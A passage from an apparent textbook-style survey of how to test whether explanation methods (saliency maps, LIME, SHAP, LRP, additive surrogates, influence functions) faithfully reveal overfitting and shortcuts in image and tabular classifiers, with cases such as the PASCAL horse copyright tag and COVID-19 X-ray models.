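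Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of the training examples right. The networks had only memorised these examples and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still produced a sensible-looking heatmap that highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Someone using that heatmap to check for overfitting could have approved an overfitted model.

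Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these results depend on the images used. If an image contains only a digit, the heatmap for a random network may highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks with more than one object, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Heatmaps for an untrained network covered both objects. After training, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, as did the plain gradient. So Guided Backpropagation responds to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks. They conclude that the test may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

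Passing a weight-randomization test can also be misleading. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a heatmap would change for reasons that have little to do with the loss of what the network had learned. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), heatmaps from LIME and a version of SHAP kept a structural similarity of about 0.86 on two networks, although the ranking of the pixels had changed a great deal. Both methods score patches of the image whose outlines stay the same whatever happens to the model.

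*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticised the test further, but it remains in use, and the systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes it among its metrics. The test is worth running because it takes little compute and a clear failure is informative. A pass shows only that the heatmap depends on the model in some way. For example, a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of colours would pass, because any change to the weights would change the pattern.

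### Planting a cue with a known answer

A more demanding check is to build models whose workings are known and see whether the explanations match. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful shortcut. In a balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help distinguish them. A third version had no watermarks.

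The networks trained with the useful watermark relied on it. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar images and 0.79 on the balanced ones, while the networks trained on the balanced data scored 0.89 on both. Yet all five attribution methods, including two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance for both groups of networks. Faithful heatmaps should have highlighted it much more strongly for the first group. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether the network had trained on the useful or the balanced watermark explained only 2–3%.

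Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mostly to salience, meaning how much something stands out in the picture. A second experiment, on animals and vehicles in lighter and darker images, gave similar results. The team also reversed the colour encoding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, which leaves the picture itself unchanged. Several methods then gave the bright watermark less importance instead of more, as one would expect from methods that multiply by the pixel's value.

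Two details limit the conclusion. First, the researchers discarded the signs of the scores, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that the signs could carry most of the information about the model. Second, the networks trained without watermarks still responded to them. Their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs, so highlighting the watermark was partly faithful for those networks. The comparison between the useful and balanced watermarks is fairer, and it is evidence against treating a highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut.

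Some researchers set a different standard, that an attribution should credit only features statistically associated with the correct answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients among the methods that violate it. But a good model may need a feature that has no such association. Suppose the brightness of a lung patch is the sum of a disease signal and the exposure level, while the brightness of an empty corner is the exposure level alone. The best model subtracts the corner's brightness from the patch's. The corner doesn't predict disease by itself, but changing it changes the model's output, so a faithful explanation has to credit it. A user who took the highlighted corner as evidence of a shortcut would be misreading a correct explanation.

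*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for "explanatory inversion", in which an explanation works backwards from the model's output. After training, the team added a feature to the test data that closely followed that output. The model could not have learned to use this feature, so any importance assigned to it would suggest inversion. In one experiment, a bright pixel in the corner of the images drew importance away from the shapes that the model was meant to classify. The team reports that LIME and SHAP are both prone to inversion. Its remedy, which changes each feature slightly and checks how stable the scores are, reduced the inversion measure by only 1.8% on average.

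The experiment is more convincing than the measure. A network may react to a bright pixel that it has never seen before, in which case highlighting the pixel would be faithful. The inversion score itself combines F, a measure of faithfulness, with R, the correlation between changes in a feature's score and changes in the output:

inversion score = √((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2)

The ideal score is supposed to be zero, but a perfect explanation of a linear model could never score below 0.71. In a linear model, a feature's exact contribution is its coefficient times its value, so changing the feature changes its contribution and the output by the same amount, and R is 1. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high R is good or bad. These problems make its numbers hard to interpret, but planting a cue that the model can't have learned is still a useful idea.

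In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two image-and-text networks with the same architecture to answer questions such as whether there is a red square to the left of a blue circle. One network had to check the shapes' positions, while the other could ignore them because its training images never contained a red square in the wrong place. Widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish the two networks.

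Simple formulas also provide known answers. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) used models that add up separate contributions, so the right attributions follow from the formula. They measured error as cosine distance, which is 0 when the attributions are in the right proportions. For a neural network predicting house prices, SHAP's error was 0.001 and LIME's was 0.182. But in tests on 2,000 artificial models, every method got worse as the features interacted more. Ordinary neural networks have more interactions than these models, so SHAP's low error on the simple ones may not carry over.

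Planting a cue is the most informative of these checks, but the researcher who plants it knows where to look. The check doesn't show whether an explanation would help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut might be.

### How well a surrogate matches the model

Some explanations are themselves models that produce predictions, such as LIME's linear surrogate or a small decision tree trained to imitate a neural network. Their fidelity is easy to measure by comparing their outputs with those of the black box:

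fidelity = number of inputs on which the surrogate and the black box agree / total number of inputs

Low fidelity is a good reason to reject an explanation, but high fidelity doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. In the duplicated-feature example, a surrogate that outputs x2 agrees with the black box on every real input but is wrong about which feature the black box uses. Carmichael and Scheirer found that the rank correlation between a surrogate's accuracy and its faithfulness varied widely; it was 1.0 in one case and 0.2 in another.

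High average fidelity can also hide poor fidelity for one group of people. If a surrogate matches the black box for 95% of 900 patients in one group and 70% of 100 patients in another, its overall fidelity is 92.5%. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests for such gaps in data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The local explanations had an overall fidelity above 84% in every case. But when LIME was used to explain a neural network's predictions of who would pass the bar exam, fidelity for the racial group with the poorest explanations was 21.4 percentage points below average. On the income data, the gap between men and women was 20.6 points.

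On the reoffending data, these gaps were at most 2.4 points with LIME, and they were usually smaller when the black box was a logistic regression, which a linear surrogate can imitate more easily. Training the surrogate to do better on its worst cases, or training it on equal numbers from each group, narrowed some gaps but didn't remove them. Explanations that used fewer features tended to have larger gaps, which is a problem because people want short explanations.

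SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features. Balagopalan and colleagues expected this, since SHAP's scores add up to the model's output by construction. A perfect result here doesn't mean that SHAP divided the credit correctly, because incorrect scores can also add up to the right total.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A complete method guarantees that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and either its output at a baseline or its average output over a set of reference inputs. A linear method gives a sum of two models the sum of their separate scores. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, meaning roughly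 that it could behave in many different ways near an input without changing elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption.

Two models with a single feature, x, show why. Suppose we are explaining each model's output at x = 1, with a baseline of x = 0. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls linearly to 0 at x = 1.5. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so completeness requires x to get a score of 1 in both cases. But if x increases to 1.1, Model A's output rises to 1.1 while Model B's falls to 0.8. We therefore can't tell from the score whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

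The plain gradient gets this right even though it is not complete. It is 1 for Model A and −2 for Model B. A baseline close to the input, such as 0.9, would also help, giving scores of 0.1 for Model A and −0.2 for Model B.

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity, which developers often present as reasons to trust a method, don't guarantee an answer to the question a user probably has. It doesn't imply that SHAP fails on every model, and Carmichael and Scheirer found that SHAP can be almost exact on simple ones. A user who wants to know what would happen without the tag can find out more directly by running the model on images that lack it.

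### What to require of an explanation

How much checking an explanation needs depends on how it will be used. If a heatmap highlights a hospital tag, the model may rely on that tag, and the next step is to remove the tag from some images, add it to others and see whether the diagnoses change. When a heatmap is used only to suggest what to test, an unreliable one wastes some time but does little other harm.

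A heatmap that highlights the lungs needs much stronger support if it is offered as proof that the model can be trusted, because no single edit to the image can rule out every shortcut. The developer should first state the method, the class being explained, the baseline or filler, and, for Shapley values, whether they are conditional or interventional. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a checklist for reporting these details. The deletion results should beat random rankings with several different fillers, and the developer should report any surrogate's fidelity for each group of patients it will affect.

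The developer should then plant a tag in the same kind of X-rays and train two more models, one on data where the tag predicts illness and one on data where it doesn't. The developer should test both on tagged images to confirm that only the first relies on the tag. The explanation method should give clearly different heatmaps for the two models. If it highlights the tag equally in both, or the lungs equally in both, its heatmap of the original model should not count as evidence that the model relies on the lungs.

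## Finding overfitting in response curves and training examples

A gap between training and test scores shows that a model has overfitted, but not which of the patterns it learned are wrong. Heatmaps are awkward for finding these because each one covers a single prediction. Three other kinds of explanation draw on the whole training set. One plots how the output changes with each feature. Another measures how close each training example is to a point the model classifies differently. The last estimates which training examples a prediction depends on.

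### Imitating a network with one curve per feature

Some models take a few dozen named quantities as input, such as a patient's age and temperature. For these, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, train an additive surrogate, which imitates the black box by giving each feature its own curve and adding up the results:

surrogate's output = constant + curve 1 (feature 1) + curve 2 (feature 2) + … + curve p (feature p)

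They first train a neural network in the usual way and record its logits on the training data. With two classes one number per example is enough, the difference between the two logits. They then set the true labels aside and choose the constant and the curves that minimise:

average over training examples of (network's logit − surrogate's output)²

The curves add up to a logit rather than a probability, because their sum can fall outside the range of 0 to 1. They are either smooth splines or step-like functions built from small decision trees.

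To check that the curves describe the network and not just the data, the team generated 50,000 examples from a known formula that was a sum of curves. An additive model trained on the true answers had a root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight) of 0.02. A network with two layers of 512 units had an error of 0.14. Its surrogate had an error of 0.12 and missed some of the formula's sharper details. A tiny network with eight units had an error of 0.46, and so did its surrogate. Since an additive model could fit the formula almost perfectly, the flaws in the surrogates' curves must have come from the networks.

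An early version of the paper also measured fidelity, here the typical gap between an explanation's output and the network's logit. These are the results for a network that predicts deaths from pneumonia, along with each explanation's AUC for predicting the deaths themselves:

| Explanation | Gap from the network's logit | AUC on actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Additive surrogate | 0.35 | 0.822 |
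| Averaged Shapley values | 0.46 | 0.823 |
| Partial dependence | 0.47 | 0.822 |

The second method averages the Shapley values of all patients who share a feature value. Partial dependence sets one feature to the same value for every patient, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for other values. The surrogate leads, as expected, because it is the only one of the three that the team fitted to the network's outputs. In the last column, all three explanations predict deaths about equally well, so a good score on real outcomes doesn't show that an explanation follows the network closely. The main text of the current version leaves out the fidelity figures and compares explanations only by how well they predict the original labels, which is a weaker test for someone auditing a network.

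### Stretched curves and bumpy curves

The early version also used surrogates to watch a network overfit. The team made a video of the curves before, at and after the early-stopping point, where performance on held-out data is best. A significant factor in the overfitting appeared to be that the logits kept growing, in both the positive and negative directions, beyond the level that the early-stopping curves suggested was best. The team had expected overfitting to make the curves bumpier.

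These two kinds of overfitting need different fixes. Suppose a patient has a logit of −2 at the early-stopping point, which is a 12% risk of death. If further training doubles the constant and every curve, the logit becomes −4 and the risk falls to 1.8%. The curves keep their shape and the patients stay in the same order of risk, so the network has only become overconfident, and temperature scaling with T = 2 would restore the earlier predictions. Now suppose that the curve for age develops a dip at 63, because the few 63-year-olds in the training data happened to survive. Dividing every logit by two would make the dip shallower, but the network would still rank 63-year-olds too low in risk.

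The observation fits what Guo and colleagues measured in image networks, where log loss on test images climbed while the error rate fell. On its own, though, it is weak evidence, because it rests on a video of five features from one medical dataset, with no figures for how much of the overfitting came from growing logits and how much from bumps. The surrogate could also have hidden some bumps by averaging each curve over all the patients, or added some, because tree-based curves tend to be jagged where data are scarce. The main text of the current version doesn't mention the observation.

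A developer could test it on another network by fitting one surrogate at the early-stopping point and another at the end of training, then plotting the later curves' values against the earlier ones. The curves would have stretched if the points fell along a straight line with a slope above 1, and changed shape if the points scattered around the line.

### When asthma seemed to protect patients

Response curves can also expose a pattern that holds in the data but would be dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model whose curves are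 all straight lines. But a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who needed a hospital bed could have sent asthmatics home. Test scores would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care. In that respect, the pattern was more like a shortcut than overfitting.

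The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same rule, though nobody showed this, and chose logistic regression for use on patients. They knew of several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind it might contain.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained an additive model that also had ten terms for pairs of features. The model learned directly from the patients' outcomes, not as a surrogate for another model, and its curves are the whole model, so they describe it exactly. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above a random forest's 0.846. The graph for asthma, which has only two values, showed a lower risk for patients who had the condition. An expert could repair the model by setting that term to zero or redrawing it. The graphs also showed lower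 risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Researchers in the 1990s project had not noticed these effects, which may have the same cause as the one for asthma.

The curve for age showed possible overfitting. Risk levels off above 90 and then appears to drop after 100. The team had trained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and drawn error bars from the variation among the results. Few patients were older than 95, and the error bars were wide enough to allow a flat line, so the researchers attributed the drop to mild overfitting. They were less sure about a jump in risk at 86 and suggested training on another sample to see whether it persisted. Someone who applies this check to a surrogate should also retrain the network on each resample. Otherwise the error bars will show only how much the surrogate varies.

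The problem with the heart rate curve was missing data. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had entered normal rates as zero, but the model still produced a curve across that range. The researchers recommend showing a histogram of the data under each curve, which makes such gaps easy to see.

Surrogates of real networks have produced similar surprises. In the early version of the surrogate paper, a network trained on credit data was supposed to lower its output as the time since an applicant's newest account increased, but the surrogate's curve went up. The team then tested the network itself by giving every applicant the same value for that feature and varying it, and the output rose for 70% of applicants.

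People still have to notice that something is wrong. Tan and colleagues showed explanations of a network that predicted bicycle rentals to people with some training in machine learning, and told them that the data contained one error. The error was that winter had higher demand than spring. A third of those who saw additive curves found it, compared with 8% of those who saw a decision tree. The two groups totaled only 24 people, so the difference is uncertain, but most people in both groups missed an error they had been told to look for.

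### What the curves miss

An additive curve shows a feature's average effect, which can conceal effects that depend on another feature. Suppose a model outputs +1 when two yes-or-no features agree and −1 when they differ, and all four combinations are equally common. For each value of either feature, the output is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages zero. The best additive surrogate therefore has two flat curves at zero, even though the two features completely determine the output. A fidelity check would find a typical gap of 1 between the surrogate and the model, but it would not identify the interaction that the curves missed.

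The bicycle data contain a milder example. Rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days, but around midday at weekends. A single curve for the hour blends the two patterns. When Tan and colleagues added terms for pairs of features, the surrogate's error in predicting rentals fell from 0.98 to 0.60, compared with 0.38 for the network. Pair terms made no difference on the pneumonia data, and they make the explanation longer. The 46 features in that dataset form 1,035 pairs, too many for a doctor to inspect.

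Correlated features cause a separate problem, because a suspicious bump in one feature's curve may come from a different feature. In another experiment, the team doubled the recorded rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees, left the rest of the data unchanged and trained a new network. A bump appeared in the temperature curve, as it should have, but one also appeared in the curve for how warm the day felt, a feature that almost duplicates temperature in these data (a correlation of 0.988).

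Memorising one patient is an extreme kind of interaction. A network could pick out a single 63-year-old by an unusual combination of age, temperature and blood results, and change its prediction for that person alone. This would hardly move any of the curves, because they are averaged over thousands of patients. Finding memorised examples requires methods that can be applied to each example separately.

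### Distance to a different answer

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its answer switches from one class to another. If an overfitted model bends this boundary around individual training examples, more of them will lie close to it. Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, propose using this closeness to measure overfitting. Around each training example they draw 1,000 random points within a fixed distance, and calculate what could be called a flip rate:

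flip rate = nearby points that the model classifies differently / all nearby points drawn

They then average the flip rate over the training set. The points that change the answer are counterfactual examples, though they need not be realistic.

With two features, the random points fill a circle around the example. If the boundary is straight and half a radius away, 20% of the circle lies beyond it. At a tenth of a radius, 44% does, and the flip rate approaches 50% as the example approaches the boundary. So a rising average flip rate means training examples are getting closer to the boundary.

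The team trained models on two small datasets, one about drinking water and one about air quality. The average flip rate rose with training accuracy. The rate was lower in networks trained with dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of a network during training.

Neither result shows that the flip rate measures overfitting. Training accuracy also rises when a model is learning something useful, and the main plots don't compare the flip rate with the gap between training and test accuracy. The rate rose even for logistic regression, whose boundary stays straight throughout training and can't bend around individual examples, so examples can evidently get closer to the boundary for other reasons.

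The measure also can't detect the growing logits described earlier. Doubling every logit makes the model more confident but leaves the boundary where it was, so the flip rate doesn't change. The flip rate also becomes hard to estimate as the number of features grows. With two features, a boundary half a radius away gives a flip rate of 20%. With the 46 features of the pneumonia data, the same boundary gives a rate of about 1 in 8,000, so 1,000 random points would usually include no flips.

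Comparisons between models are especially risky. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily a directed search could change the answers of models with nearly the same accuracy, though it didn't measure overfitting. On handwritten digits, two models one percentage point apart in accuracy differed by 65 points in the share of answers the search could flip. On chest X-rays, the gaps were one point in accuracy and 27 points in flipped answers.

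Some of this could be because different networks represent images on different scales. But that can't explain the results of a second experiment, in which Gemou and colleagues kept one network fixed and retrained only its final layer from different random starting values. Accuracy was fairly stable, but the share of flipped answers still varied substantially. Changing the strength of weight decay also moved the boundary, with almost no effect on accuracy. A high flip rate alone therefore can't identify an overfitted model. It may still be useful within a single training run, if a developer plots it beside the held-out loss and the two rise together.

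*Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) turns the idea into a training method by adding a penalty that is stronger for examples close to the boundary. This may reduce overfitting, but a developer who trains with the penalty can no longer use distance from the boundary as an independent check, because training has optimised that distance directly.

### Tracing predictions to training examples

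The measure of memorisation in the first section requires retraining the model without the example in question. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk as the death rate among training patients with the same diagnosis. If 500 of 1,000 patients with a common diagnosis died, leaving out one of the dead changes the predicted risk from 50% to 49.95%. If only two patients had a rare diagnosis and one of them died, leaving out the one who died changes the predicted risk from 50% to zero, because the nonzero risk came entirely from that patient.

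Doing this for every example in a training set of 10,000 would take 10,000 rounds of training. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, use them to calculate how much each example affects the model's prediction for that same example:

memorisation score = −(gradient of the probability of the example's label) × (inverse curvature of the training loss) × (gradient of the example's loss)

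The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term shows how the example pulls on the model's parameters. The middle term converts that pull into a movement, which is small where the training loss curves steeply because the other examples hold the parameters in place. The first term converts the movement into a change in the probability of the example's own label. The minus sign makes the score positive when including the example raises that probability.

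The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction, which isn't true of ordinary neural networks. The calculation also uses the curvature of the loss, which is a table with one row and one column per parameter. For the X-ray classifier from the first section, which has about 7 million parameters, the table would have 48 trillion entries. Researchers avoid writing out the full table, but the calculation still takes a lot of computing power. Zheng and Jiang cut some of their training sets to 10,000 examples and trained only the last layers of their language model.

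Their results on 6,920 sentences from film reviews look sensible. On average, 23% of the phrases in a negative sentence were positive, compared with 36% in the most memorised tenth of negative sentences and 15% in the least memorised tenth. The model had mostly memorised unusual cases, such as reviews that praise a film's premise before condemning it.

Memorising some training sentences also helped the model on test data. Removing the most memorised 30% of the sentences and retraining lowered test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 0.70. A high memorisation score is therefore a reason to inspect an example rather than delete it, since it may be mislabelled or may be a rare case that the model needs.

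Zheng and Jiang then identify which words the model had to memorise. Their method, memorisation attribution, adapts Integrated Gradients to divide the memorisation score among the words, using a sentence of blanked-out words as the baseline. The model had to memorise the features that pointed towards the wrong answer. In a negative review that began with "tremendous promise", those positive words were among the most memorised. In a picture of a cat that looked like a frog, the most memorised pixels were around the frog-like belly.

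Blanking out the highest-ranked words reduced the memorisation score much more than blanking out random ones. This shows that the method correctly divides the score among the words, but not that the score itself is right, because the same influence function produced both the score and the ranking. The retraining experiment is better evidence for the score, but only for large groups of examples.

Memorised examples may also be detectable inside an image network. In *Explaining Model Overfitting in CNNs via GMM Clustering*, Dou, Mu and colleagues (2024) examine filters, the small pattern detectors that make up a convolutional network. They flag any filter that responds to a handful of images very differently from how it responds to the rest. In all eight pairs of networks for which they give counts, the overfitted network had more flagged filters than the well-trained one. The difference varied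 widely, from 12 in the well-trained network against 55 in the overfitted one to 32 against 36 in another pair. They also report that removing flagged filters lowered training accuracy and raised validation accuracy, as one would expect if those filters stored peculiarities of the training set.

### Influence in language models

Language models have far more parameters and training data, so influence is harder to estimate and check. One faster method, TracIn, skips the curvature calculation and adds up how similarly two examples would change the parameters at several points during training. But any such estimate needs to be checked against real retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours for that check, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

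*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares families of attribution methods and warns that any one of them may give an incomplete view of which data influenced a model. It also warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. For example, a company in a dispute over its training data could report only the method that assigns the least influence to the disputed texts. An auditor should therefore use more than one method and choose them before seeing any results.

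### Choosing among the methods

The three approaches need different levels of access, and they detect different things:

| Method | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive surrogate | The model's outputs on many examples with named features | Overconfidence that stretches the curves, bumps, implausible patterns such as the asthma effect | Most interactions, single memorised examples |
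| Flip rate | The model's answers near each training example | Training examples close to the decision boundary | Overconfidence that leaves the boundary in place |
| Influence functions | The model's parameters and its training data | Individual examples that the model has memorised | Patterns that many examples share |

An outside auditor can fit a surrogate to a closed two-class model if the model returns probabilities, because the logit can be computed from a probability p as ln(p / (1 − p)). Measuring a flip rate requires only the predicted classes and the training examples, or at least similar ones. Normally only the developer can use influence functions.

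The easiest first step for a developer is still to compare accuracy and log loss on training and held-out data. If accuracy is similar on both but log loss is worse on the held-out data, overconfidence is the likely problem, and temperature scaling is worth trying before any of these methods. If accuracy is also worse, memorisation scores can show which examples to inspect, and on data with named features a surrogate can show where the curves have changed shape.

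Influence functions would not easily reveal the hospital tag shortcut from the first section. Removing one of the 450 tagged images of sick patients would hardly change the model, because it would learn the same rule from the other 449. But a network that relies on the tag can correctly classify the 50 tagged images of healthy patients in training only by memorising them. If it behaves like the models that Zheng and Jiang studied, memorisation attribution should highlight the tags in those images. A developer who finds the same small mark on many of the most memorised images would have good reason to test whether the model depends on it.

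## Finding shortcuts in heatmaps

Memorised examples can reveal a shortcut, but the best-known discoveries of shortcuts in image models came from heatmaps. The most famous one involves photographs of horses and is an example of the Clever Hans effect.

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. The horse had been responding to small, unintentional movements that people made when the taps reached the right number. Asking more questions in the usual way would only have produced more correct answers, so Pfungst had to change what the horse could see to discover this.

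### Tracing an output back to the pixels

The heatmaps in the horse case came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes the score that a network gives to a class and passes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. At each step, a neuron divides its share of the score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

relevance of neuron i = sum over neurons j in the next layer of (contribution of i to j / all contributions to j) × relevance of j

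Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, a tag and a pair of ears. Neuron A receives 3 from the tag and 1 from the ears, so its value is 4. Neuron B receives 2 from the ears and nothing from the tag. The score for "horse" is A plus half of B, which is 5. Working backwards, we assign 4 of the 5 points to A and 1 to B. A's 4 points split into 3 for the tag and 1 for the ears, and B's 1 point goes to the ears. The tag ends up with 3 points and the ears with 2.

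Each neuron passes on exactly what it received, so the pixels' scores add up to the output:

sum of all pixels' relevance = the network's score for the class

This lets us total the scores over a region and say, for instance, that the tag accounts for three fifths of the score. In practice the sum is often approximate. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the total in the first formula is close to zero and the shares become huge. The usual correction for this absorbs a little of the relevance.

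As with SHAP, LRP scores can add up to the right total and still be wrong. Both versions of LRP that Clark and colleagues tested highlighted even a watermark that had been useless in training, so any shortcut an LRP heatmap suggests still needs checking.

### The tag on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One is a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small edge patterns in each area of a picture and feeds the summaries to a linear model. The other is a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

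The network did better than the Fisher vector classifier overall, but the two were almost level on horses. The network's average precision was 81.60% and the Fisher vector classifier's was 80.45%. A model scores 100% on this measure when it ranks every horse picture above all the others.

The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where there was a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test data had this tag because they came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

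The team then cut the tag out of a picture in which the Fisher vector classifier had recognised a horse. The classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also put a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier correctly found no horse in that picture, but it wrongly detected one after they pasted in the tag.

A tag on one picture in five can't by itself produce an average precision of 80%, so the classifier must have used other cues. Many of the remaining pictures came from riding competitions, and the heatmaps for those highlighted the hurdles. The classifier similarly recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

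Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of the models relied on the tag. The Fisher vector classifier keeps separate summaries for different areas of the picture, so it can easily learn a mark that always appears in the same area. The network had already learned what horses look like from ImageNet, which has categories for zebras and sorrel horses. This explanation is plausible, but the two models differed in too many ways for the comparison to show whether it is right.

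### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Someone had to look at individual heatmaps to find the tag, and nobody can look at all of them in a large dataset. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, reduces the work by sorting the heatmaps into groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as a grid of 20 × 20.
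3. Link each heatmap to the few others that it most resembles.
4. Work out from the links how many separate groups there are, and which heatmaps belong to each.
5. Inspect examples from each group and decide whether the cue they share is a proper one.

The fourth step uses a table called a graph Laplacian, which has each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two heatmaps share a link. The table has a set of characteristic numbers, called eigenvalues, and the number of zeros among them equals the number of groups with no links between them. Four heatmaps that form two separate pairs give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link with a strength of 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one eigenvalue is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.1 to 2 still shows that there are two groups.

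For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the tag in upright pictures
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding
- detecting the tag in wide pictures

The tag accounts for two of the four groups because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, and the tag's position on the grid depends on the picture's shape. Neither the pictures themselves nor the neural network's heatmaps separated in this way, so the groups came from how the Fisher vector classifier used the pictures.

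The eigenvalues can also help researchers decide which classes to inspect first. When the team ranked all 20 classes by how clearly their heatmaps separated into groups, "horse" ranked first for the Fisher vector classifier. "Aeroplane" ranked near the top for the neural network, which led the team to the unexpected finding that the heatmaps for one group of aeroplane pictures highlighted the top and bottom edges.

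The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels along its border. In pictures of aeroplanes in flight, this produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to associate plain strips with aeroplanes. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

They checked this by filling the strips with different colours and patterns. Random noise lowered the network's score for "aeroplane" the most, on average, and sky blue lowered it the least. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain strips in a suitable colour raised the score, especially at the top and bottom. The aeroplane itself still affected the network's score more than the strips did, so this was a weaker shortcut than the horse tag. But this shortcut was in the model that had looked sound in the horse comparison, and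 the researchers had introduced it themselves while preparing the data.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Lapuschkin and colleagues were experts examining their own models, but an earlier experiment tested whether other people would notice a shortcut when shown an explanation. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a bad classifier. They chose 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and the classifier learned to detect snow.

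They showed 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning ten of its predictions. Eight were right. The two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without any. The students then saw the same pictures again with LIME explanations, which left visible only the patches that had counted most towards the answer:

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
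| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the conditions made the flaw easy to find. The researchers had built it in, and the snow was easy to recognise and covered much of the picture. The two mistakes had already led 12 students to suspect it. The study also had no group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

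### COVID-19 models that recognised the source

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained networks in the same way to find out how the networks made their predictions.

The positive training images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, while the negative ones came from 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital. This was an obvious weakness, because any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

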